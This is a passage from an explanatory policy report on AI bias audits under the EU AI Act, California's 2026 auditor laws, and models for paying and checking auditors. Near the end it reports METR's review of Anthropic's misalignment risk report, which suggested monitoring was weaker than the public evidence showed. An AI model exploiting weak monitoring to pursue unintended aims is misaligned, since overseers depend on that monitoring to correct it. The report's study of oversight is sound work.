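Unlike the American neutrality rules, which apply only to models that the government buys, the EU AI Act also covers private business. It requires a company to check for bias before selling an AI system that the Act classifies as high-risk. These systems include tools for sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers, assessing students and deciding on welfare benefits. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name.

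Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data "in view of possible biases" that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Vyoma Raman and colleagues note in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that lawmakers added that qualification after an early draft had set a stricter rule. Article 10 doesn't specify a metric or an acceptable level of bias.

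### How a standard gets legal force

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have often written only the essential requirements for a product and left the technical details to private standards bodies. For the AI Act, the Commission gave this job to CEN and CENELEC, which work through a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission's request included procedures for detecting and addressing bias and "proxy discrimination", in which a neutral-looking detail such as a postcode stands in for race.

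Companies don't have to follow the resulting standards, but they have a strong reason to. Once the European Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". This means authorities treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. In a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that when its officials review a standard, they check, among other things, that it leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that others could reproduce the tests.

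### Missed deadlines

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

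The delay helped persuade lawmakers to postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came out that July. The duties now start on December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The draft standard on managing bias is prEN 18283. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes a working draft that circulated in March 2026, with five weeks for comments. A draft for public comment followed in October. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a companion draft, prEN 18284, which covers dataset quality, including how to measure whether datasets are representative.

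So far the Official Journal has cited only one standard for the Act, on quality management, about nine months after public comments ended. At the same pace, the bias standard would be cited in the second half of 2027, leaving providers very little time to apply it before the duties begin.

To compare groups, a provider has to know who belongs to them, which was often impossible in New York's hiring audits. Article 10 of the Act lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. Davenport writes in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that his working group did not standardise this provision because the provision is a permission rather than a requirement, and because the group had little earlier work to build on and didn't know how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary". The 2026 amendments extend the legal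 basis for some of this processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so more companies may have to interpret that phrase.

### What the draft requires

*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes the October draft. Providers must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list includes age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, none of which New York's audits have to cover. For each risk, the provider chooses a metric, justifies it, and, before testing, sets how much error it will tolerate. The provider records all this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

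The draft acknowledges that a system can't score best on every fairness metric at once, but it leaves the choice between them to the provider. The hiring tool described earlier had equal error rates but selected 50 of 100 people from one group and 32 of 100 from the other. A provider that chose error rates would report no gap, while one that chose selection rates would report an impact ratio of 0.64. Either provider could credibly justify its choice. The official scope, in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", so the companies' wishes partly determine which biases the standard covers.

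The draft is stricter about proof, because the provider must show that the system is acceptable and can't just fail to find a problem. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15 percent of the time, so an ordinary significance test would find no clear difference and the provider could call that a pass. But if the provider has to show that the gap is probably below five percentage points, the tool fails. A tool that advanced exactly 50 of each would fail too, because 100 people per group are too few to rule out a five-point gap. With a 5 percent risk of wrongly passing a tool at the limit, the provider would need at least this many people in each group:

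n = 1.645² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 541

A provider with less data could escape the problem by declaring a wider tolerance. Fixing the tolerance in advance prevents a provider from widening it after seeing the results, but not from choosing a wide one to begin with.

Providers must test the data and the system's output, but tests of what happens to people afterwards are only recommended. A provider that runs only the required tests could miss the kind of harm found in the experiment with Llama 2's résumé summaries, which appeared only when a simulated manager used the summaries.

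### Who checks the provider's work

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Most providers can do the assessment themselves, but some need a "notified body", an independent assessor that a national authority has approved.

| System | Who assesses it under Article 43 |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education, welfare and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
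| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, when the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems without such standards | A notified body |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

For biometric systems, finishing the standards would reduce outside scrutiny, because providers that follow them would no longer need an outside assessor. For a hiring tool, the provider chooses the metric, sets the tolerance, runs the test and declares the result, which isn't an audit in the usual sense. Adding independent assessors would raise the problem of who approves and pays them, which California's legislators have recently taken up.

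Napolitano also objects that only the provider and the authorities will see the bias profile. People whom the system rejects have no right to know in advance which definition of fairness the provider chose. She points to Facebook's job advertisements, which equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found discriminatory in 2025. In France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93 percent of the time and those for mechanics to women 6 percent of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. The campaign group Global Witness discovered this through outside scrutiny of the system. Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that its algorithm aims to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. A private bias profile could have contained the same reasoning, and no outsider could have disputed it.

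New York's law is weaker than the EU's in most respects, but it does make the audits public.

### Forty-three checks in software

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) shows what a self-assessment of a generative system could look like before the standards are ready. It turns the Act's technical requirements into 43 pass-or-fail checks that software runs before release, at release and while the system is in use. Nine checks cover robustness, eight cover the risk register, and five cover the output, including bias. The origin of the data, human oversight and record-keeping have seven checks each. When a check depends on a chosen number, the software records the number and the reason for it.

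Some of the checks suit software well. One of the two test cases was a financial advice chatbot that looked up answers in 84,000 documents. Its operators rebuilt the collection weekly, and over six weeks the chatbot's rate of false statements on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percent. The Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". Since the model itself had not changed, nobody reassessed the chatbot. The software compares a digital fingerprint of the documents with the one from the last assessment, so it caught the first rebuild.

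Other requirements need a number that the law doesn't supply. Article 15 requires "appropriate levels" of robustness, which Paul and Nandy turn into a minimum pass rate on a set of attacks:

minimum = the higher of (a) a floor for that field and (b) the provider's claimed pass rate minus a permitted decline

If a provider claims 95 percent and permits a decline of three points, the minimum is 92 percent. If it claims only 85 percent and the floor is 90 percent, the minimum is 90 percent. Without a good floor, a provider could lower its own minimum by claiming less. Paul and Nandy would take the floor from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one exists.

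Bias is even harder to measure, because a chatbot that gives advice doesn't select or reject anyone. Its advice may instead be unfair in its framing, for example if it urges women to be cautious and describes opportunities to men. Paul and Nandy reduce framing to eight features that software can measure.

| Feature | What the software measures |
|---|---|
| Tone of the recommendation | How positive or negative the advice sounds |
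| Risk framing | Words about caution relative to words about opportunity |
| Certainty | How often hedging words such as "might" appear |
| Strength | The number of direct instructions |
| Reading level | The school grade needed to follow the text |
| Density of claims | Assertions per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Qualification | How often the model adds a disclaimer or refuses |
| Specificity | The number of explicit figures |

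As in a name-swap test, the tester changes only one detail about the user, here age, income, nationality or apparent gender. The system fails if any feature differs significantly between groups after correcting for the eight tests. With 500 requests, the advice chatbot failed three of the eight tests, most clearly those on risk framing and the strength of its recommendations. Its operators had never tested it for bias, so they learned something new even from a crude test.

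For the chatbot, the software found the same eight problems as a manual audit by lawyers and engineers, and took 18 hours of labour instead of 72. It also matched all four manual findings on a marketing text generator. These results are a promising sign that software can save time on collecting evidence, but much weaker evidence that it measures compliance, because they cover only two systems and nobody yet knows whether authorities will read the Act as Paul and Nandy do. For example, Paul and Nandy list a bias finding about the marketing tool under Article 10, although the article doesn't apply to that tool because it was not high-risk.

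### What the eight features leave out

The features describe how advice sounds but capture little of what it recommends. If a chatbot suggested a cheap index fund to men and an expensive loan to women, a human reader would notice the problem immediately. The chatbot would still pass all eight tests if its advice to both groups had the same tone, certainty, reading level and number of figures.

The test can also fail a system for giving good advice. The tester changes income, among other details, but sensible financial advice depends on income. A person earning €15,000 a year should probably hear more about the risks of an investment than someone earning €150,000. The method has no step for deciding which differences are justified, so a developer could pass by making the chatbot ignore relevant facts. And since the tester changes one detail at a time, the test could miss worse treatment of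 groups defined by more than one trait, such as older women.

The pass rule also has a statistical weakness. A chatbot passes if the test finds no significant difference, and differences are harder to detect with fewer requests. A provider that sends 50 requests is more likely to pass than one that sends 5,000, even if their chatbots are identical. The draft European standard avoids this by making the provider prove that the system is acceptable. Paul and Nandy's software already records the size of each difference, so they could adopt the same approach by setting a tolerance for each feature.

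Paul and Nandy concede that the features simplify framing and will miss biases they don't measure. They warn that the main danger is misplaced confidence, because a pass covers only the checks and thresholds that were written down. They argue that an assessor can at least see and dispute those choices, whereas a human auditor may never state theirs. This is an advantage over a vague assurance that a team looked for bias, provided the assessor reads the full record as well as the result.

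### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model has duties under Article 10, even though it has never seen the model's original training data. The model's developer must instead give documentation to the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Paul and Nandy read the Act as letting the hiring company rely on that summary and document only the data it controls, such as examples it used for further training. Much of what shaped how the model evaluates applicants therefore falls outside the examination that Article 10 requires.

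The Act gives developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", additional duties, including evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents. The European Parliament notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. Developers can instead sign a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025, but signing it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

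Signatories to the code with systemic-risk models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The four risks they must always assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is only among the further risks for them to consider, so a model could complete the external evaluation without being tested for how it treats different groups.

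Raman and colleagues criticise the code for prioritising serious incidents over the cumulative effects of biased output. A slightly stereotyped answer will never count as a serious incident, even if millions of people get one. They also doubt that computing power, which the Act uses to presume systemic risk, is a good guide to unfairness, because a very simple model can discriminate badly when a bank or employer relies on it.

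But they don't want a fixed fairness requirement for general-purpose models either, partly because removing a bias for one use can make a model worse for another. A model trained never to produce racist language may be unable to do useful work such as finding the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning homes.

They would instead require developers to study how their training decisions affect later bias, and to disclose which companies use their models and for what. This disclosure matters because many employers may rent the same model, and an applicant it underrates could then be rejected for one job after another. The companies that deploy a model should disclose whom it serves, how it personalises answers and what people use it for, but share the more sensitive details only with auditors and agencies. They should also combine tests from before and after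 release, using real and artificial data and both internal and external testers.

Raman and colleagues accept that disclosure alone doesn't prevent discrimination. Collecting details about users' race or sexuality can also endanger the people it is meant to protect. Their argument is convincing for a general-purpose model, but it gives no reason to exempt a finished hiring tool from a fixed test, because the tool's use is already known.

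### Should engineers' committees settle questions of rights?

Standards bodies have long decided technical matters such as how much weight a lift cable must bear. In questions to the European Commission (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that the AI standards are the first harmonised standards to deal explicitly with fundamental rights. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that lawmakers have handed hard moral questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. The committee arguably lacks the authority to answer those questions itself, but companies, unions and rights groups may never agree on answers it could adopt.

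Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large technology companies dominate the work. The European Commission replied that writing technical specifications requires industry's expertise, and that companies will be the standards' main users. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Outsiders can't easily check this because the committee doesn't publish its members' employers. A headcount also doesn't show who has the time to write the text. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration by the Commission, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

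The best reply to the critics is that without a standard, each company would settle the same questions alone. The eight features and their thresholds came from two researchers, and a company's engineers would probably consult even fewer people. The committee at least includes trade unions and consumer groups. The public can comment on its drafts, the Commission can reject them, and the European Parliament or a member state can still formally object after the Commission approves a standard.

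That reply works only if the standard itself decides something. The current draft would improve matters by making companies record and defend their choices, but they would still choose the metric and the tolerance. A company could gain a presumption of conformity by following a procedure in which it set its own pass mark. The Commission will have to decide whether this meets its rule against arbitrary choices.

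Davis and Schmidt understand why the committee might hesitate to go further, since one detailed rule could hardly suit both a credit score and an exam grader. But the rules could differ by use. Elected lawmakers could set a metric for a few common uses such as hiring, as New York's City Council and its consumer agency did together. The Commission can also write "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, though in early 2026 it had no plans to. Publishing the bias profiles would be simpler than either option, and would let rejected applicants and researchers challenge a company's definition of fairness.

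## California's 2026 laws on AI auditors and what an audit market needs

New York lets almost anyone audit a hiring tool, and the EU lets most companies assess their own. California's legislators instead started with two laws on professional AI auditors, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register of these auditors. SB 813 creates a higher rank, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors whom the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires companies to hire an auditor of either kind.

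### The register

From January 1, 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" must first register with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A professor who runs a name-swap test on a chatbot for her own research probably wouldn't need to register, because she is checking the chatbot's output and has no client.

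Auditors must tell the agency which California laws they audit against, which certificates they hold and which standards they apply, and the agency publishes the answers. They must also explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid, although they may redact trade secrets. A firm that advertises a fairness score would therefore have to give some reason to think the score measures fairness. The requirement doesn't apply to firms that make no such claims about their methods.

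The independence rules resemble those for financial auditors. A firm can't audit a company if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count. The firm can't evaluate a system or process that it helped design or run, and it can't assign anyone to the audit who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months.

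An earlier version of the law made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final law only bars an individual from looking for or accepting such a job while working on the audit, so an auditor could accept an offer the day after it ends. AI companies and their auditors recruit from the same small pool of experts, so the 12-month wait would have affected many people. It would also have kept companies from rewarding a lenient auditor with a job soon after the audit.

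The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and competence rules if they comply with their profession's own standards. The agency can adopt extra independence rules for registered auditors, but these would apparently not bind accountants. Complaints about accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and a firm may not retaliate against an employee who does so. The agency may investigate, and can remove the firm from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years, so an inspector could redo an old audit, but the law doesn't require anyone to.

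The agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees may not exceed the cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors split a $5 million annual cost equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford but a university laboratory probably couldn't. The state can charge less and make up the difference, so the fee it sets will partly determine who can be an auditor.

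### The independent verification organisations

The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria for IVOs, a year before the register has to open. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and identify suitable metrics, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result.

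Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency has to consider existing standards and convene working groups to identify more, but the law doesn't require it to decide what makes a system safe or fair. So two IVOs could test the same chatbot differently and reach opposite conclusions, as two auditors would have in Vladimirova and colleagues' work if one had used stories and the other memos.

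The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a July staff analysis, describes an earlier draft that went further. Under that draft, a seven-member state commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for systems that do substantially better. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. That is a reasonable objection to having seven people write every standard, but a weaker one to having a public body choose a metric for a few common uses, such as hiring. Legislators removed the commission altogether.

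Unlike Europe's draft standard on bias, California's law has somebody outside the company choose the metric. This doesn't help, though, because SB 813 lets the company shop around for the auditor with the easiest test.

### How the legal shield disappeared

SB 813 has changed a lot since March 2025, when it offered AI companies protection from lawsuits if they obtained a certificate from a private body designated by the Attorney General. The table shows how that protection shrank.

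| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit on an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The defendant wins unless its misconduct was intentional |
| After the April 2025 hearing | The court presumes that the developer took due care, but evidence can overturn this |
| Final law, September 2026 | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The first version of the bill gave close to full immunity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer, because negligence would not be enough. The protection would also have discouraged companies from looking for problems in a certified system, because finding one and ignoring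 it would be closer to intentional misconduct.

The committee's staff expected a "race to the bottom" among certifiers too. Because the certificate would have so much legal value, clients would have a reason to buy it from whoever granted it most easily, and certifiers competing for them would have a reason to lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, told the committee that only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them.

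Senators weakened the shield to a presumption that spring, and it was gone by the time legislators rewrote the bill around voluntary standards, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The Senate approved the final text 37–0.

Removing the shield was right, because an injured person shouldn't lose a claim over a private firm's mistake. But the shield was also the main reason for a company to want a certificate, and nothing has replaced it. The remaining rule may even discourage some companies from getting audited. A clean audit is useful evidence of care, but a report listing ten deficiencies, six of them unfixed a year later, could be more useful to the person suing than to the company. New York's employers face the same problem when they publish a low impact ratio.

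### Where demand could come from

California's legislators have often proposed compulsory AI audits and then removed them. Earlier versions of SB 53, on the most advanced models, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, required audits, but the enacted versions did not. SB 503, on biased AI in health care, lost its audit requirement while still in the legislature. In July 2026 the Assembly committee's staff found that no such requirement had ever become law in the state, though a bill on automated decisions and two on companion chatbots were still pending.

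The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business associations told legislators that the AI auditing system was "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards and no framework for auditors' conduct. They have a point, since the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) also found current practice in AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. But few people will train for a profession with no guaranteed customers, and legislators won't require audits until there are enough auditors. TechNet also opposed the two bills meant to fix this, partly because other states are writing their own versions and companies might face conflicting rules.

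The new laws are an attempt to build the auditing profession first. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) told CIO Dive that she sees them as a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". Until then, demand for audits has to come from customers, from companies that want to reassure the public, or from laws elsewhere.

Several of these were under discussion in 2026. In May, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers, and the governor indicated he would sign it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), with a section on independent verification. The same month, Anthropic published a proposal for mandatory evaluations, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei,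 compared testing advanced models with testing aircraft. On September 29, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary.

| Proposal | Who gets assessed | Against what | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of large models with revenue above $500 million, every year | The bill's rules on managing catastrophic risk | State officials can see the report, and the public gets a summary |
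| Draft federal bill | Large frontier developers, twice a year | The bill and the developer's own risk framework | A federal centre, which publishes combined findings |
| Anthropic's proposal | Developers of advanced models, regularly | A list of severe risks | The public gets the evaluator's review |
| White House accord | The six companies, voluntarily | The companies' own controls | An independent committee of each company's board |

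The first three would create real demand for audits, because a company couldn't decline. The accord probably won't create much. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

New York's experience shows that requiring audits is not enough. Companies that must buy an audit but don't care about the findings will look for a cheap one, and weak enforcement lets them do so safely. Whether compulsory audits are worth having depends largely on how auditors are paid.

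### Evidence from pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state. Gujarat already required many plants to have a private firm audit their emissions every year. The plants chose their auditors and often paid them less than it cost to measure emissions properly.

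The researchers divided 473 plants into two groups at random. One group continued as before. For the other, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid all the auditors the same fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which is called back-checking. In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

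Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference was mainly due to incentives rather than to some auditors being more honest than others.

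The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution because the regulator acted on them.

A little arithmetic shows why each part of the scheme could matter. Let g be what an auditor gains from a false report, such as repeat business, c the chance that somebody checks the report, and L the loss if the auditor gets caught. A purely selfish auditor will lie if:

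g > c × L

Suppose a false report is worth two audit fees to the auditor. If engineers check one report in five, the auditor must stand to lose at least ten fees if caught, or it has a reason to lie. If they check one in 100, it must stand to lose at least 200. Random assignment and central payment reduce the gain from a false report (g), because the plant can't reward a friendly auditor with next year's contract, and back-checks increase the chance of getting caught (c).

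California's laws mostly raise L, by threatening auditors with removal from the register or the loss of IVO status. They barely change g, since companies still choose and pay their auditors. The ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but auditors can still be lenient in the hope of being rehired. The laws also don't provide for routine back-checks, so c depends on whistleblowers and unhappy clients, and clients are unlikely to complain about a flattering report.

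The Gujarat experiment is a limited guide to AI audits. The researchers changed several things at once, so the effect of random assignment without back-checks is unknown. Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant, an instrument to measure it and a chimney where a second engineer could repeat the measurement. If two evaluators disagree about whether a language model is safe, both may be honest, so a back-check can't establish that one of them lied. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI models and few outsiders can evaluate them.

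Audits of hiring tools are much closer to the Gujarat case, because there are many employers, the impact ratio has a fixed formula, and a second auditor can recalculate it from the same records. Back-checks in New York would have quickly caught the ratios above 1 and the scores from a random number generator. So the experiment supports central payment and checking most strongly for fairness audits that already have an agreed metric, and only weakly for judgements about catastrophic risk.

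### Five ways to organise auditors

Companies paying their own auditors is the most common arrangement, but there are at least four others.

| Arrangement | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company pays | New York's hiring audits, California's IVOs | Costs taxpayers little and can grow quickly | The auditor wants to be rehired |
| A state agency tests | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Has no client to please | Officials can face political pressure or keep results secret |
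| An industry body organises the work | The Frontier Model Forum | Knows the technology and has money | Answers to the companies |
| A non-profit evaluates | METR | Can criticise without losing a sale | Depends on donors and on the company's permission |
| An international body audits | None yet for AI with worldwide powers | One assessment could serve many countries | Governments have to agree on the powers and the criterion |

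The US government already tests some models itself. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, sometimes with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A private auditor would struggle to get that kind of access. But the tests concentrate on national security, and outsiders can't judge them without knowing the criteria. In August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for evaluating models, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. On September 9, the day Newsom signed California's laws, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the president to release the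 framework.

The Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up, has published advice on outside assessment but doesn't police its members. One purpose it lists for outside assessment is to add expertise or staff when a developer's own team needs them (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). This work is useful, but it is closer to consulting than auditing because the outsider is helping the developer rather than checking its claims.

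Non-profits avoid some of these conflicts but tend to be small. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that small assessors can easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either test their own models or choose the outsider who does. Anthropic's proposal also mentions government money or a pooled fund.

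The closest model for an international body is probably the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well its member states oversee aviation safety and leaves oversight of the airlines to national regulators. The EU's AI Office has power over general-purpose AI models in 27 countries. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop the office held on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need.

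A mixture of these would be better than any one alone. Companies could pay into a common fund, a public body could randomly assign private or non-profit auditors and check a sample of their work, and the auditors would supply the technical expertise the state lacks. This is roughly the Gujarat system. California could move towards it by having the agency redo a few audits each year from the records auditors must keep, though random assignment would probably need a new law.

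### Competence

An auditor of a hiring tool needs to understand statistics, employment law and how recruiters actually use the software, while an auditor of an advanced model may need to know how to attack a computer network. AB 1405 doesn't set an exam and leaves each firm to put together a team with suitable skills. Desai (2026), the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, writes in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* that technical evaluators understand how models behave, that assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

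The special route for accountants favours the second kind. Accountants are good at checking whether a company follows its own procedures, and California's definition of a covered audit fits that skill. But they aren't specifically trained to judge whether a benchmark measures bias. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran its fairness test every month and documented the results, without assessing whether the test was any good.

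The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the UK's technology department, raises similar concerns about Britain's AI assurance market, listing quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the main problems.

### Access, and what the public gets to see

Neither California law gives auditors a right to see any of a company's materials. AB 1405 requires the report to describe important gaps in the auditor's evidence and access, so a company that withholds something risks having that disclosed in the report. The Illinois bill and the federal draft would require developers to give auditors the materials they need.

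A recent review shows how much access can change a conclusion. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, examined this assessment that October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, though mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

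METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is a good argument for giving evaluators unredacted documents and letting them publish a verdict on what the public can't see. But outsiders can't check METR's judgement of the withheld examples, so they have to trust METR, which makes its independence and competence matter more. No law required Anthropic to cooperate, and the company could end the arrangement, so it is fair to ask, as Aswad (2026) does in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, whether its approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

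Access doesn't guarantee a useful result either, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues. An evaluator could spend a month inside a company and learn little without a clear question and the right to report the answer. METR's review was informative partly because it tested a specific written claim.

California's laws are weak on publication. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. IVOs must send the agency and the legislature a yearly account of their methods and changes in their funding, but they don't have to report their findings about particular systems. If a California auditor makes the mistakes that researchers found in New York's published audits, probably only the client will know, and the client may not object.

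There are decent reasons to keep parts of an audit report private: a detailed description of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals, and a company may be less open with an auditor who publishes everything. The Illinois bill therefore gives the full report to officials and a summary to the public. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a fairness audit, because a table of selection rates doesn't help anyone attack a system.

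### Protection for uninvited testers

Many of the most useful tests so far came from people no one hired to run them, including the academics who ran name-swap tests and the journalists at ProPublica. They don't need a client, so they can ask questions a client would rather avoid. But they usually test through an ordinary account, which the company can close, and the company's terms of use may forbid some kinds of tests. They may also worry about being sued.

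Software security researchers have some legal protection when they look for flaws in good faith. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury suggested at a workshop that AI could learn from this, although evaluating AI is more complicated than evaluating ordinary software. A security flaw is usually easy to recognise once found, but a biased answer may be one random result among thousands. Testers may therefore need to send far more requests than a normal user, which can look like abuse.

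California's laws protect an audit firm's employees who report misconduct by the firm, but not outsiders who test a model without permission. This gap matters more because the audits are voluntary, and an outside researcher may still test the model of a company that declines to hire an auditor.

### What developers, auditors and campaigners want

Almost everyone involved supports some form of independent assessment, but their versions differ in ways that suit them.

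Audit firms want clear rules about who counts as an auditor. Desai criticises the White House accord because it calls for independent assessment without defining independence, qualifications or conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She is right about this, and she admits that her firm, Schellman, sells the kind of accredited assessments she recommends. Rules based on accreditation would help established firms like Schellman and could exclude newcomers. The head of BABL AI, which audits hiring tools, testified in favour of AB 1405, and Fathom sponsored SB 813 throughout. Their vested interests don't make them wrong, but someone else should check whether the rules they support make it too hard for new auditors to enter the market.

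The largest developers now ask for compulsory assessment, preferably under a single federal law. OpenAI said it would prefer a national requirement but called California's laws a step in the right direction. A national rule would save the companies from meeting different demands in each state. It could also burden smaller rivals more, since an audit costs a start-up a larger share of its revenue. The Illinois bill avoids this by applying only to the largest firms. Anthropic's proposal makes a real concession by letting evaluators publish criticism of the company that gave them access.

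CDT, which doesn't sell audits, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a bad system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The paper cites New York's law as an example of a duty too narrow to change employers' behaviour. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

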